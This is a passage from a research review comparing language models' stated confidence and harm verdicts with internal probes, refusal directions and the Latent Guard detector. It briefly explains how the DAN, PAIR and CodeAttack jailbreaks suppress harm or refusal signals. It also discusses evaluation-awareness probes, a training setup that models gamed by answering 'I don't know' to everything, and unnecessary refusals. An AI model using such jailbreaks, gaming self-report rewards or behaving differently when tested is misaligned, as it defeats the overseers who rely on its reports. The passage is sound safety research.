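The first version reported M-ratios on TriviaQA of 0.85 for Mistral, 0.98 for the Llama chat model, and 1.05 for both Gemma and the base Llama model. Mistral had the highest d′ but appeared to have the least efficient confidence. However, the questions were open, which forces the M-ratio close to 1, as explained earlier. The remaining differences between models had little to do with self-knowledge and mostly followed the relative widths of the two bell curves, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

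In the second version, Cacioli withdrew the M-ratio and used one of Dayan's measures, the percentage by which a model's confidence reduced uncertainty about which answers were right. This reversed the ranking, with Mistral now highest (33%) and Gemma lowest (14%). Results for individual subjects changed just as much. Geography went from Gemma's best subject, with an M-ratio of 1.51, to its worst, at 6.5%.

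The second version also found that less accurate models had more informative confidence. The rank correlation was −1.00 on TriviaQA, but with only four models, a random ordering would produce that correlation one time in 24. Cacioli was cautious about the result and offered a mundane explanation: weak models make many blatant errors, which tend to come with low confidence, whereas stronger models' remaining errors are near misses.

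Marking errors may also have affected the comparison. A program marked each answer by comparing it with a list of accepted ones. Cacioli's earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), used the same procedure on three of the same models and included a human check of 1,200 of the program's decisions. The check put the rate of missed matches (correct answers marked as wrong) at 30.1%. Most occurred because the list was incomplete or the model's answer was too wordy. Cacioli assumed at the time that these misses affected all conditions equally and so did not distort the comparisons.

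That is reasonable when a single model answers the same questions at different temperatures. It is less safe for comparing models, because a wordy model may lose more of its right answers than a terse one.

Uneven marking can create a difference between models, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and each reports high confidence on 75% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. The marking program makes no mistakes on the first model's answers, but it marks 30% of the second model's right answers as wrong. That adds 180 false errors, 135 of them on high-confidence answers. The second model's type-2 false-alarm rate rises from 0.45 to 0.54 and its type-2 AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.60, although both models are equally good at recognising their own errors.

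Harm studies can avoid the problem with open questions by asking for a verdict of harmful or harmless. Uneven marking is harder to avoid, because marking often depends on style. For example, a program that detects refusals by looking for stock phrases will make more mistakes on a model that refuses in unusual words. If researchers then ask that model to predict whether it will refuse, some of its correct predictions will be marked wrong. Researchers need to check a sample from each model by hand, preferably before comparing the models, because a single pooled sample would not reveal the uneven marking.

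*LLMs as Signal Detectors* also tested the effect of temperature. Cacioli had predicted that raising the temperature would shift the criterion without changing sensitivity, much as rewards and penalties do with human participants. Instead, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 from the lowest temperature to the highest, while the base Llama model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 59% to 34%. A higher temperature changes the model's answers, so its confidence at each temperature applies to a different set of answers. Even with the marking errors, this is a good reason to hold the temperature fixed when comparing a model's verdicts on harm with its confidence in them.

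### Confidence on a scale from 0 to 100

Many researchers ask models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models this way on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up more than 78% of its ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

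The models still preferred round numbers on scales with unusual endpoints. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of ratings were multiples of five, although only about 20% of the available values are. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of one model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the models' ratings mostly stayed near the top instead of spreading out, and their M-ratios fell.

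Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. It gave the highest M-ratio in all six models and in a seventh that they added for this comparison. The M-ratio rose from 0.92 on the usual scale to 0.95 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 was worse than either.

On the usual scale, these M-ratios ranged from 0.62 to 0.92, close to the results of Servajean and Servajean, but they need some caution. Cacioli's objection seems to apply here too, because Dai and Wang calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, and they don't describe any of their tasks as a choice between two answers. Comparing scales is also a problem, because changing the scale changes the threshold for high confidence, which can affect the result even if the model's self-knowledge stays the same. Dai and Wang counted a rating as high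 confidence if it was above 90% of the maximum, or above 95% in a second analysis. With the first cut-off, a rating of 95 out of 100 is high, but on a scale from 0 to 10 only a 10 is.

The 0–20 scale also reduced calibration error in all six main models, so it is worth trying. The evidence that models cluster their answers on a few round numbers is much stronger, because it only requires counting the answers. In a harm study, this clustering could make a model's stated confidence look less informative than the probabilities the model used to produce it.

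### Whether training improves access or only the answering habit

If a model's reports about itself are poor, developers might train it to give better ones. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried this with trivia in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked the model each question in one conversation and asked whether it knew the answer in another. From the yes-or-no replies they calculated a type-2 d′, which isn't corrected for accuracy as the M-ratio is, but which rewards a model less for always saying yes than simple agreement does. Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly said whether it knew the answer 90.7% of the time, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have been right about itself more often by always saying yes. Its type-2 d′ was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2.

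Park and colleagues' training method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model with small random changes to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Each copy earns one point for a right answer and one for correctly saying whether it knew the answer. The method then moves the original weights towards those of the best-scoring copies, and repeats. Rewarding right answers was necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the match between the model's answer and its statement about whether it knew the answer, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question. A model trained only to predict its own refusals could score well in a similar way, by refusing everything and predicting that it would.

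ESMA raised the type-2 d′ of every open model tested. In the smallest, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, it rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy stayed about the same. The model could have gained better access to information about what it knew, or it could have only picked up a better habit of answering.

Some of the gain does look like a habit. Park and colleagues recorded the model's yes-or-no replies and also measured the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The table below compares the replies and the probabilities, converting each type-2 d′ to an AUROC with the formula for two equally wide bell curves, which is only approximate for type-2 data.

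| Model | AUROC implied by replies, before → after | AUROC of probabilities, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.56 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.75 | 43% → 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.58 → 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 36% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.68 → 0.75 | 50% → 61% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.56 → 0.73 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 47% → 59% |

Before training, the smallest model's probabilities contained more information about its mistakes than its replies did. The two probabilities were often close together, and Park and colleagues note that small fluctuations can then determine the model's reply. Training pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1. That alone could have made the replies nearly as informative as the probabilities, without any new access to internal information. But the shift towards 0 and 1 can't explain why the probabilities' AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.75,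 because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the questions.

Other training methods changed models' response habits more than how well their confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration training cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5 3B from 73% to 2%, but raised its type-2 d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41. R-Tuning, which teaches models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, scored very well on its own measure but lowered type-2 d′ from 0.44 to −0.24. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies, was more successful. One common form, GRPO, raised the smallest model's type-2 d′ to 0.70.

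The better ranking could still come from cues in the questions. A model might learn, for instance, that it tends to do well on questions about actors and badly on those about battles. Several tests by Park and colleagues are evidence against a shortcut that works only on the training questions. The smallest model's type-2 d′ also rose on three other question sets, and in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, although its accuracy in those languages was below 10%. In a format not used in ESMA, where the model could answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, agreement in Qwen2.5 3B rose from 60% to 78%. On school science questions that require some reasoning, the smallest model's type-2 d′ reached only 0.22, but the 7B model's rose from 0.19 to 0.53. These uneven results make it hard to predict how much training on trivia would improve judgments of harm.

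The most direct test used invented facts. Park and colleagues taught the smallest model the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. Its type-2 d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while simple agreement fell from 54% to 49%. The model had therefore become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its criterion was poorly placed. General knowledge about which topics are hard could not have helped much here, but recognising questions from its training might have. The model got about half the questions right, which suggests that the test mixed questions it had been taught with others it had not. Recognising the taught questions would still use internal information, but it would be simpler than checking whether it could produce the answer.

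Park and colleagues also found that the largest 10% of the weight changes produced about three-quarters of the smallest model's gain. This suggests that a limited part of the model matters most, but the changes could be just as concentrated if the model had learned a habit instead of gaining better access.

To help settle the matter, a researcher could train one probe on the original model's activations to predict which questions it will answer correctly, and another on its activations after ESMA. If both probes reached an AUROC of 0.80, say, while the AUROC of the model's own probabilities rose from 0.67 to 0.75, the model would probably have gained better access to information it already had. If the second probe did much better than the first, training would have changed the information itself, or at least made it easier to read. A classifier trained only on the text of the questions would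 show how well the model's correctness can be predicted without its activations.

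## What probes find about harm inside models

Comparing a model's stated judgments of harm with its internal ones requires a good measurement of the internal ones. Probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations, seem to provide one. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that small classifiers reading the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three public datasets. (F1 is high only if a classifier catches most harmful items and most of the items it flags are harmful.) *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that harmful and harmless requests could be separated linearly in 12 models, using a direction fitted to 100 examples of each kind. The 12 included base models, which have had no training as assistants, and "abliterated" models, which have lost their tendency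 to refuse.

These results do not show whether the classifiers detect harm itself or something that usually comes with it, such as alarming words or an upcoming refusal.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harm from refusal by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

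The researchers sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Activations for refused harmful requests formed one cluster, and those for answered harmless requests formed another. The model also answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones, and these mistakes help separate harmfulness from refusal. At the last instruction token, their activations lay closer to the cluster that matched the request's harmfulness, while at the last template token they lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. Of the neighbouring tokens the researchers checked, the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

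Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their interpretation. A model might answer a harmful request because it misjudges the request as harmless. In that case, the last template token could also represent harm, but incorrectly. The clustering results can't rule this out, so the researchers ran steering experiments.

The harmfulness direction comes from the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction comes from the last template token. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two was only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did.

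### Steering the answer to a question about harm

Adding either direction to the activations on a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so ordinary steering doesn't tell the two apart. The experiment mentioned in the first section, called the reply-inversion test, does. It asks whether the request could cause harm, so a harmful request calls for a "yes", and the model may answer only "Certainly" or "No". Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

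| Direction added | Answer when the user wants to make a cake | Answer when the user wants to make a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Harmfulness | Certainly | – |
| Harmfulness, reversed | – | No |
| Refusal | No | No |

Steering with the harmfulness direction therefore ordinarily produces a refusal, but here it produces "Certainly". A direction that only made negative words more likely, or affirmative ones, would not have both effects. This is good evidence that a model's stated judgment can depend on an internal representation of harm.

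The refusal direction is harder to interpret. It leaves the correct "No" about the cake unchanged, but it changes the correct answer about the bomb to an incorrect "No". Zhao and colleagues think it directly triggers words that convey refusal, including "No", without changing how the model represents the request. That makes the cake example weaker evidence than it looks, since a push towards "No" would also leave a "No" unchanged. It also suggests that a tendency to refuse could distort a model's stated judgment, making it call a bomb-making request harmless only because "No" is also a way to refuse.

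One reader of the researchers' online summary noticed that this part swapped the expected answers. Another asked what "refusal rate" meant in the chart. In the ordinary steering experiment, it was the share of replies containing stock phrases such as "Sorry", but here it seemed to be the share of "No" answers. The reader objected that a model that was really refusing would not answer at all. If steering along the refusal direction mostly produced "No", that might undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal.

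The researchers confirmed that the chart showed the share of "No" answers, because the prompt allowed only two answers. They said the term "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and agreed that its effect may be shallower than a true refusal. They expected that without the forced choice, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

Asking whether the request is safe instead of harmful, with the same two answers, would help settle this. If the refusal direction only favours "No", it should make the model call a request about a cake harmless under the original wording and unsafe under the reversed one. The harmfulness direction should make the model call the request harmful under both.

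### The Latent Guard detector

Zhao and colleagues also used the clusters to build a detector called Latent Guard. At each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the activations at the last instruction token and the average for harmful requests, then subtracts their similarity to the average for harmless ones. It averages these differences over all layers and flags the request if the result is zero or more. For example, in a two-layer model with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the harmful averages and 0.6 and 0.4 to the harmless ones, the score would be (0.2 + 0.1)/2, or 0.15, and Latent Guard would flag the request.

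On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasive prompts that the model had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate Meta model trained to detect unsafe content. The internal signal also changed little after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions. Zhao and colleagues concluded that models' internal understanding of harm is more robust than their refusals. If so, that understanding would be a natural standard for checking models' stated judgments.

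### Following the request or following the model

Mishra and colleagues tested this conclusion in October 2026 on 15 open chat models from four developers. They compared 38 "readers", or methods for turning activations into a harm score, with 19 at each of the two token positions. The readers included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and refusal directions, some with training sets of several sizes.

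As the first section explained, they treat a score as a mixture of a judgment of the request and the model's plan to refuse it. The two parts can't be measured separately, because the plan depends on many of the same features as the judgment. But models differ in what they refuse, and this makes a test possible. Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score separates the prompts A refused from those it answered, and π_BA the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

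Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both scores are copies of one judgment of the request, Π is 0. Every prompt that A refused, B answered, so a shared score that ranks A's refusals higher in 70% of pairs ranks B's higher in the other 30%, and 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. If each score instead ranks its own model's refusals higher in 70% of pairs, Π is 0.4. The researchers used the probability that the model's first word would be a typical opening of a refusal as a reference for a pure plan, which gave a Π of 0.45.

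On 1,048 prompts, 410 of them harmful, Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06) at the last instruction token and 0.23 (0.19 to 0.25) at the last template token. The separation that Zhao and colleagues reported therefore also appeared in a larger group of models, under a test that doesn't rely on clusters.

A second test supported this result. Mishra and colleagues compared a model's refusals and answers on prompts that the same share of other models had refused. Among harmful prompts, the instruction-token score separated the model's refusals from its answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.76 for the template-token score. The separation was weakest on harmless prompts, where the instruction-token score still followed the model's own unnecessary refusals in six models, mostly ones that refuse a lot. The tests also can't detect any part of the plan that all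 the models share.

The evidence gave less support to the original reason for choosing these two positions. When the researchers removed the closing template tokens, replies mostly became incoherent rather than more compliant, according to a judge model. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share with replies that actually complied fell from 88% to 10%, or from about 34 requests to 23.

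### How well the scores detect harm

A detector's score can depend on the request and still be a poor measure of whether the request is harmful. On ordinary test prompts, every activation-based detector that Mishra and colleagues tried had an AUROC of at least 0.998. But a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.96 to 0.98, so these prompts test little beyond vocabulary.

The researchers therefore assembled 2,248 prompts whose wording is misleading about whether they are harmful. The harmful ones use slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's refusals). Some of the harmless ones use the same jailbreak techniques, and others contain violent words, such as a request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph.

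To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 24 of 536. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, as published | Last instruction token | 0.62 | 22.5% |
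| Linear probe | Last instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, as published | Last template token | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The word-frequency classifier ranked above Latent Guard at its intended position in every model. The classifier had 2,000 training examples of each kind, while the published Latent Guard had only 100, but giving Latent Guard 2,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65. It also caught 23% of harmful prompts, while the model itself refused 32%.

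The linear probe, also trained on 2,000 examples of each kind, did much better. But it did only about as well as a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text from a separate model, so most of what the probe found could have come from the wording. The probe was clearly better than the classifier only on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher and it was ahead in all 15 models.

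Moving Latent Guard to the last template token raised its catch rate to 44%. The typical gain over refusal within a model was 7 percentage points, smaller than the gap between the two medians. Several results suggest that this gain came from tracking the refusal decision more closely. Refusal directions at the same token caught 40% to 45%. Training the linear probe there on more harm labels made it worse, though more labels should have helped if it had been detecting a judgment of harm. It went from 8 points above refusal with 100 examples of each kind to 2.5 points below with 2,000, while Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

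Some of the gain also came from refusals that the researchers' phrase-matching method had missed. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that the method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Of the 38 readers, every one that clearly beat the model's own refusals had a Π of at least 0.25.

The one exception came when Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds using only the harmless prompts with alarming words. Probes and small neural networks trained on 2,000 examples of each kind then caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did, and their outputs mostly did not follow the models' refusal decisions. The best sentence-embedding classifier gained only 3 points from the same training examples, so the activations contained useful information that this classifier had not learned. At that threshold, however, the linear probe at the last instruction token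 flagged 59% of harmless prompts with jailbreak devices, whereas the models refused 4%. One flagged prompt was a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, placed inside a fictitious system upgrade.

Llama Guard 3 did badly on persuasive prompts in Zhao and colleagues' study, but Mishra and colleagues found that it ranked those prompts better than Latent Guard did in every model. The results differ because of the threshold. At its usual threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged, but rewording lowered its AUROC by at most 0.03. In signal detection terms, its d′ barely changed and its criterion was in the wrong place.

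A high detection rate on harmful prompts alone can overstate how well a probe distinguishes them from harmless ones. With a more lenient threshold, the linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful prompts that models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts.

All of these detectors fell well short of how accurately harm can be detected from the prompt text. Jev, a commercial classifier that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, reached an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 67% of the harmful prompts without access to any activations. Mishra and colleagues don't know Jev's size or training data, and it may be much larger than the models they studied. They also didn't test probes that combine several token positions, so their probes could have missed a judgment spread across the prompt.

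### High scores that have little to do with harm

A probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when a model has learned almost nothing. The developers of OLMo-3 7B released versions saved throughout its training. In the earliest ones, which are close to the random starting point, a direction computed from the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts already separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.9. A network this early in training can't represent harm, but its activations still differ because the prompts contain different words.

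Rewriting the test prompts in different words lowered the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories of harm, but not for violence or privacy. The early scores were close to chance only when the harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones. In that test, scores rose during training, as one would expect if the model was learning something about harm.

Probes of fully trained models can also detect wording rather than harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocuous but kept the structure. One probe classified all the original AdvBench prompts correctly but flagged 72.5% of the innocuous versions as malicious. It had learned the phrasing of the instructions and certain trigger words.

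XSTest, a public set of prompts, makes such shortcuts harder by using the same alarming words in harmful and harmless prompts. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the probes beat the best text-only classifier on XSTest by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, even on types of prompt missing from their training data. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes appear to use information beyond the wording, but how much depends heavily on the test.

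It also depends on the language. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. In the easy test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. In the hard test, both kinds came from XSTest. These are some of the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
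|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe looks nearly perfect in every language on the easy test, but it is barely better than guessing on the hard test in Amharic. Results were similar for a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B.

Poor translation can't easily explain the whole decline. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English and found Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese about equally accurate, but AUROC fell by 0.21 for Telugu, 0.04 for Arabic and 0.02 for Vietnamese. AUROC tended to fall further in languages whose words break into more tokens, which accounts for roughly half of the differences between languages. With only nine languages, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of tokenization from that of the amount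 of training text in each language.

The near-perfect scores in English and French warrant some caution. For English, the researchers split the prompts at random, so prompts built on the same pattern could appear in both training and testing. For the other languages, the test prompts were translations of the training prompts. Balani and Panda also cite work by Schwarz in which a probe's AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic and form.

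### Harm that appears during the reply

Harm may not show up in a model's activations until the model has started to answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In addition to the harmfulness and refusal directions for the prompt, they computed the same two for the reply, using activations averaged over its first 32 tokens. They obtained harmful replies by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations. The reply's harmfulness direction is the difference between the activations for harmful and harmless replies, and its refusal direction is the difference between those for refusals and harmful replies.

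They found that jailbreaks differ in which signal they suppress. DAN, which asks the model to play a character without restrictions, left the harmfulness signal in the prompt intact but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR, which rewords the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal intact. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both. Since the attacks succeeded, the PAIR result means a model can comply even when the refusal signal in the prompt is active.

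The DAN and PAIR attacks produced strong harmfulness and refusal signals during the reply, similar to those of ordinary harmful replies, but the models kept writing. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal came too late to change a reply already under way. CodeAttack produced weaker signals, and the paper at one point groups CodeAttack replies with the harmless ones.

Chua and colleagues describe the model as knowing what it is producing. A more cautious reading is that, by this stage, the activations include information from the harmful text the model has just written. The direction was built to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so it should respond to what the model has written. Running a text classifier on the same 32 tokens would show how much information the activations add beyond the text itself.

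Some evidence suggests that training can use the signal to make models more resistant to attacks. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the models so that harmful requests activated internal representations of both harmfulness and refusal, in the prompt and in the reply. On Llama, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced it to 16%, but the model then refused 24% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 3.5% for the new method. The new method reduced CodeAttack's success rate only from 35% to 29%, as would be expected if the method strengthens an existing signal and CodeAttack leaves little of it to strengthen.

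Chua and colleagues measured activations and refusals, not stated verdicts, but their results suggest that a model's verdict could depend on when it is asked. A model might call a PAIR prompt harmless if asked before replying, then call the same exchange harmful if asked again a few sentences into its reply. Both verdicts would match its activations at the time.

### When a property is readable but rarely mentioned

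The closest thing to an item-by-item comparison between a probe and a model's own words concerns whether the model is being tested, rather than harm. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* covers six open models. The researchers built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. At the best layer in each model, the direction separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

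They then gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark three times. GPT-5.4 graded every reply from 0 to 3 for signs that the model had recognised a test. In every model, at least 93.9% of replies scored 0. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the grades stayed below 0.19. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was no higher than random directions could produce. Reading the activations at the end of the reply, where they could reflect everything that GPT-5.4 had graded, didn't improve the correlation.

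Part of this weakness comes from the design. The AUROC measures how well the probe separates tests from ordinary use, but the correlation covers only the test prompts. A probe could separate the two groups well without ranking the tests among themselves. Positive grades are also rare, which limits the correlation. If 6% of replies get a positive grade, even a probe that ranked all of them above every other reply would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.41.

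Nobody asked the models whether they were being tested, so they also had no particular reason to mention it. Answers to a direct question about harm would vary much more, and could agree with a probe much better.

Steering the activations towards the test side of the direction raised the average grade by between 0.2 and 1.5 points in the four models where the researchers tried it. So the direction could affect what a model said, although its natural value barely predicted what the model would say about a given prompt. The reply-inversion test has the same limitation for harm, because it doesn't show that requests with higher natural scores are the ones that models call harmful.

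### What a probe can stand for

Among these options, the best probe to compare with a model's stated judgment of a request is one at the last instruction token, trained on a few thousand examples that include harmless requests with alarming words. Its score is better understood as an estimate of how harmful the request looks to the model, based largely on wording, than as a hidden verdict more reliable than the stated one. A probe at the last template token is better compared with the model's prediction of whether it will refuse. If a researcher used that probe to check judgments of harm, a model that called a request harmless and then needlessly refused it would appear to have misreported its judgment.

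The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of token. If we assume that scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow equally wide bell curves, an AUROC of 0.998 corresponds to a d′ of about 4.1, and Latent Guard's 0.62 on reworded prompts corresponds to about 0.43. If a model's stated verdicts had a d′ of 1 on both sets, its stated-to-probe ratio would be 0.25 on ordinary prompts, which would suggest that it left most of its information about harm unreported. On reworded prompts the ratio would be 2.3. Because the model computes its verdicts from its activations, this would mean that the probe was missing information the verdicts use.

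A text-only classifier trained on the same examples as the probe can help interpret cases where the probe and the model disagree about a single request. Suppose the model calls a request harmless and the probe flags it. If the text classifier also flags it, both may be reacting to words that often appear in harmful requests, and the model may well be right. If the text classifier doesn't flag it, the activations may contain information that the wording alone doesn't reveal, and the request deserves a closer look.

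A researcher could also reduce the influence of refusal training by fitting the probe to the base model and applying it to the chat model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, later training rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the base model's probe lost at most 0.011 in AUROC on XSTest. Such a probe can't have learned the chat model's refusal habits, because it was fitted to a model that didn't yet have them. It could still pick up misleading cues from the prompts' wording, so it would need the same text-only comparison.

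## Whether models can predict their own refusals and audit requests

Before a model replies to a request, a researcher can ask it whether it will refuse and whether the request is harmful. The first answer is easy to check because the researcher can send the request and see whether the model refuses, without needing agreement on what counts as harmful.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested whether models can predict their own refusals. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, and two paraphrases of each, for a total of 900. The requests had five levels of harm, from clearly safe (Level 1) to clearly harmful (Level 5). Each model read a request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated both its confidence in the prediction and the harmfulness of the request from 1 to 5. The model then received the same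 request as an ordinary message in a new conversation, and an automated classifier judged whether it had refused.

In signal detection terms, a hit is a refusal that the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen. Gondil tested four models released in 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 | 1.7% |
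| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 21.6% |

Three of the four models had a d′ at least as high as GPT-5's for telling positive sentences from negative ones. A negative criterion means a model predicts refusal too readily. In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 predicted it would refuse a request and then answered it. Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly lower d′ but was more accurate, because it tended to predict that it would answer, and it did answer most requests.

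### Easy requests and inconsistent ones

Sonnet 4's responses to many of the requests were easy to predict. Gondil gives refusal rates of 0.3% at Level 3 and 57% at Level 4, which fit Sonnet 4's totals. Someone who had never used Sonnet 4 could predict that it would answer every request up to Level 3 and refuse every request above that. If Sonnet 4 answered all the Level 1 and 2 requests and refused all the Level 5 ones, these predictions would be right about 93% of the time, the same as Sonnet 4's own.

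The rule and Sonnet 4 would make different mistakes, though. At Level 4, which Gondil describes as "likely harmful", the rule would mispredict 43% of requests, while Sonnet 4 mispredicted 20.7%. At Level 3, the borderline requests, the rule would almost never be wrong, while Sonnet 4 mispredicted 9.0%. So Sonnet 4's predictions partly distinguished the Level 4 requests it would refuse from those it would answer, but it also predicted that it would refuse some borderline requests, which it nearly always answered.

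Gondil was surprised that the error rate peaked at Level 4 rather than Level 3. The likely reason is that Level 4 is where the model's behaviour varies. Gondil suggests that models recognise Level 4 requests as harmful but have a higher threshold for refusing than they predict.

Gondil also grouped requests by how consistently each model refused them. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 96.4% on requests it consistently answered and 66.0% on those it usually answered. Gondil reports that d′ fell from 1.78 to 0.51 between these groups, and fell similarly, by 40% to 75%, in other models.

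The drop in accuracy is informative, but the drop in d′ is probably an artefact. Each request had three wordings, so a refusal rate of 20% or less generally means the model refused none of them. Without refusals, the hit rate and d′ are undefined. To avoid infinite values, Gondil adds half a hit and one refusal to the counts, which sets the missing hit rate to 0.5. A false-alarm rate of 3.6% then gives a d′ of z(0.5) − z(0.036), or 1.80, almost exactly the published figure.

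Using only three wordings also limits prediction accuracy. If a model refuses one wording and answers the other two, the same prediction for all three can be right at most 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored close to that limit, with 66.0% and 69.1% on its two groups of inconsistent requests. The Claude models scored between 75% and 79%, so they seem to have predicted some of the effects of wording. With three wordings, a request's refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This weakens Gondil's conclusion that truly ambiguous behaviour is rare, which is based on almost no request having a refusal rate between 40% and 60%.

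### What the confidence ratings add

Gondil reports how many predictions had the top confidence rating and how many of those were right. The type-2 rates, meaning the shares of right and wrong predictions that had high confidence, are not in the paper, but they follow from these figures. Sonnet 4.5 gave the top rating to 85.4% of its predictions, of which 98.3% were right, and its overall accuracy was 95.7%. Its two rates are therefore

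right predictions: 0.854 × 0.983 / 0.957 = 0.88

wrong predictions: 0.854 × 0.017 / 0.043 = 0.34

The last three columns of this table show the results of the same calculation for all four models. The type-2 AUROC is again computed from a single cut-off.

| Model | Share with top confidence | Accuracy at top confidence | Right predictions with top confidence | Wrong predictions with top confidence | Type-2 AUROC |
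|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 98.3% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Sonnet 4 | 65.2% | 96.4% | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | 89.8% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
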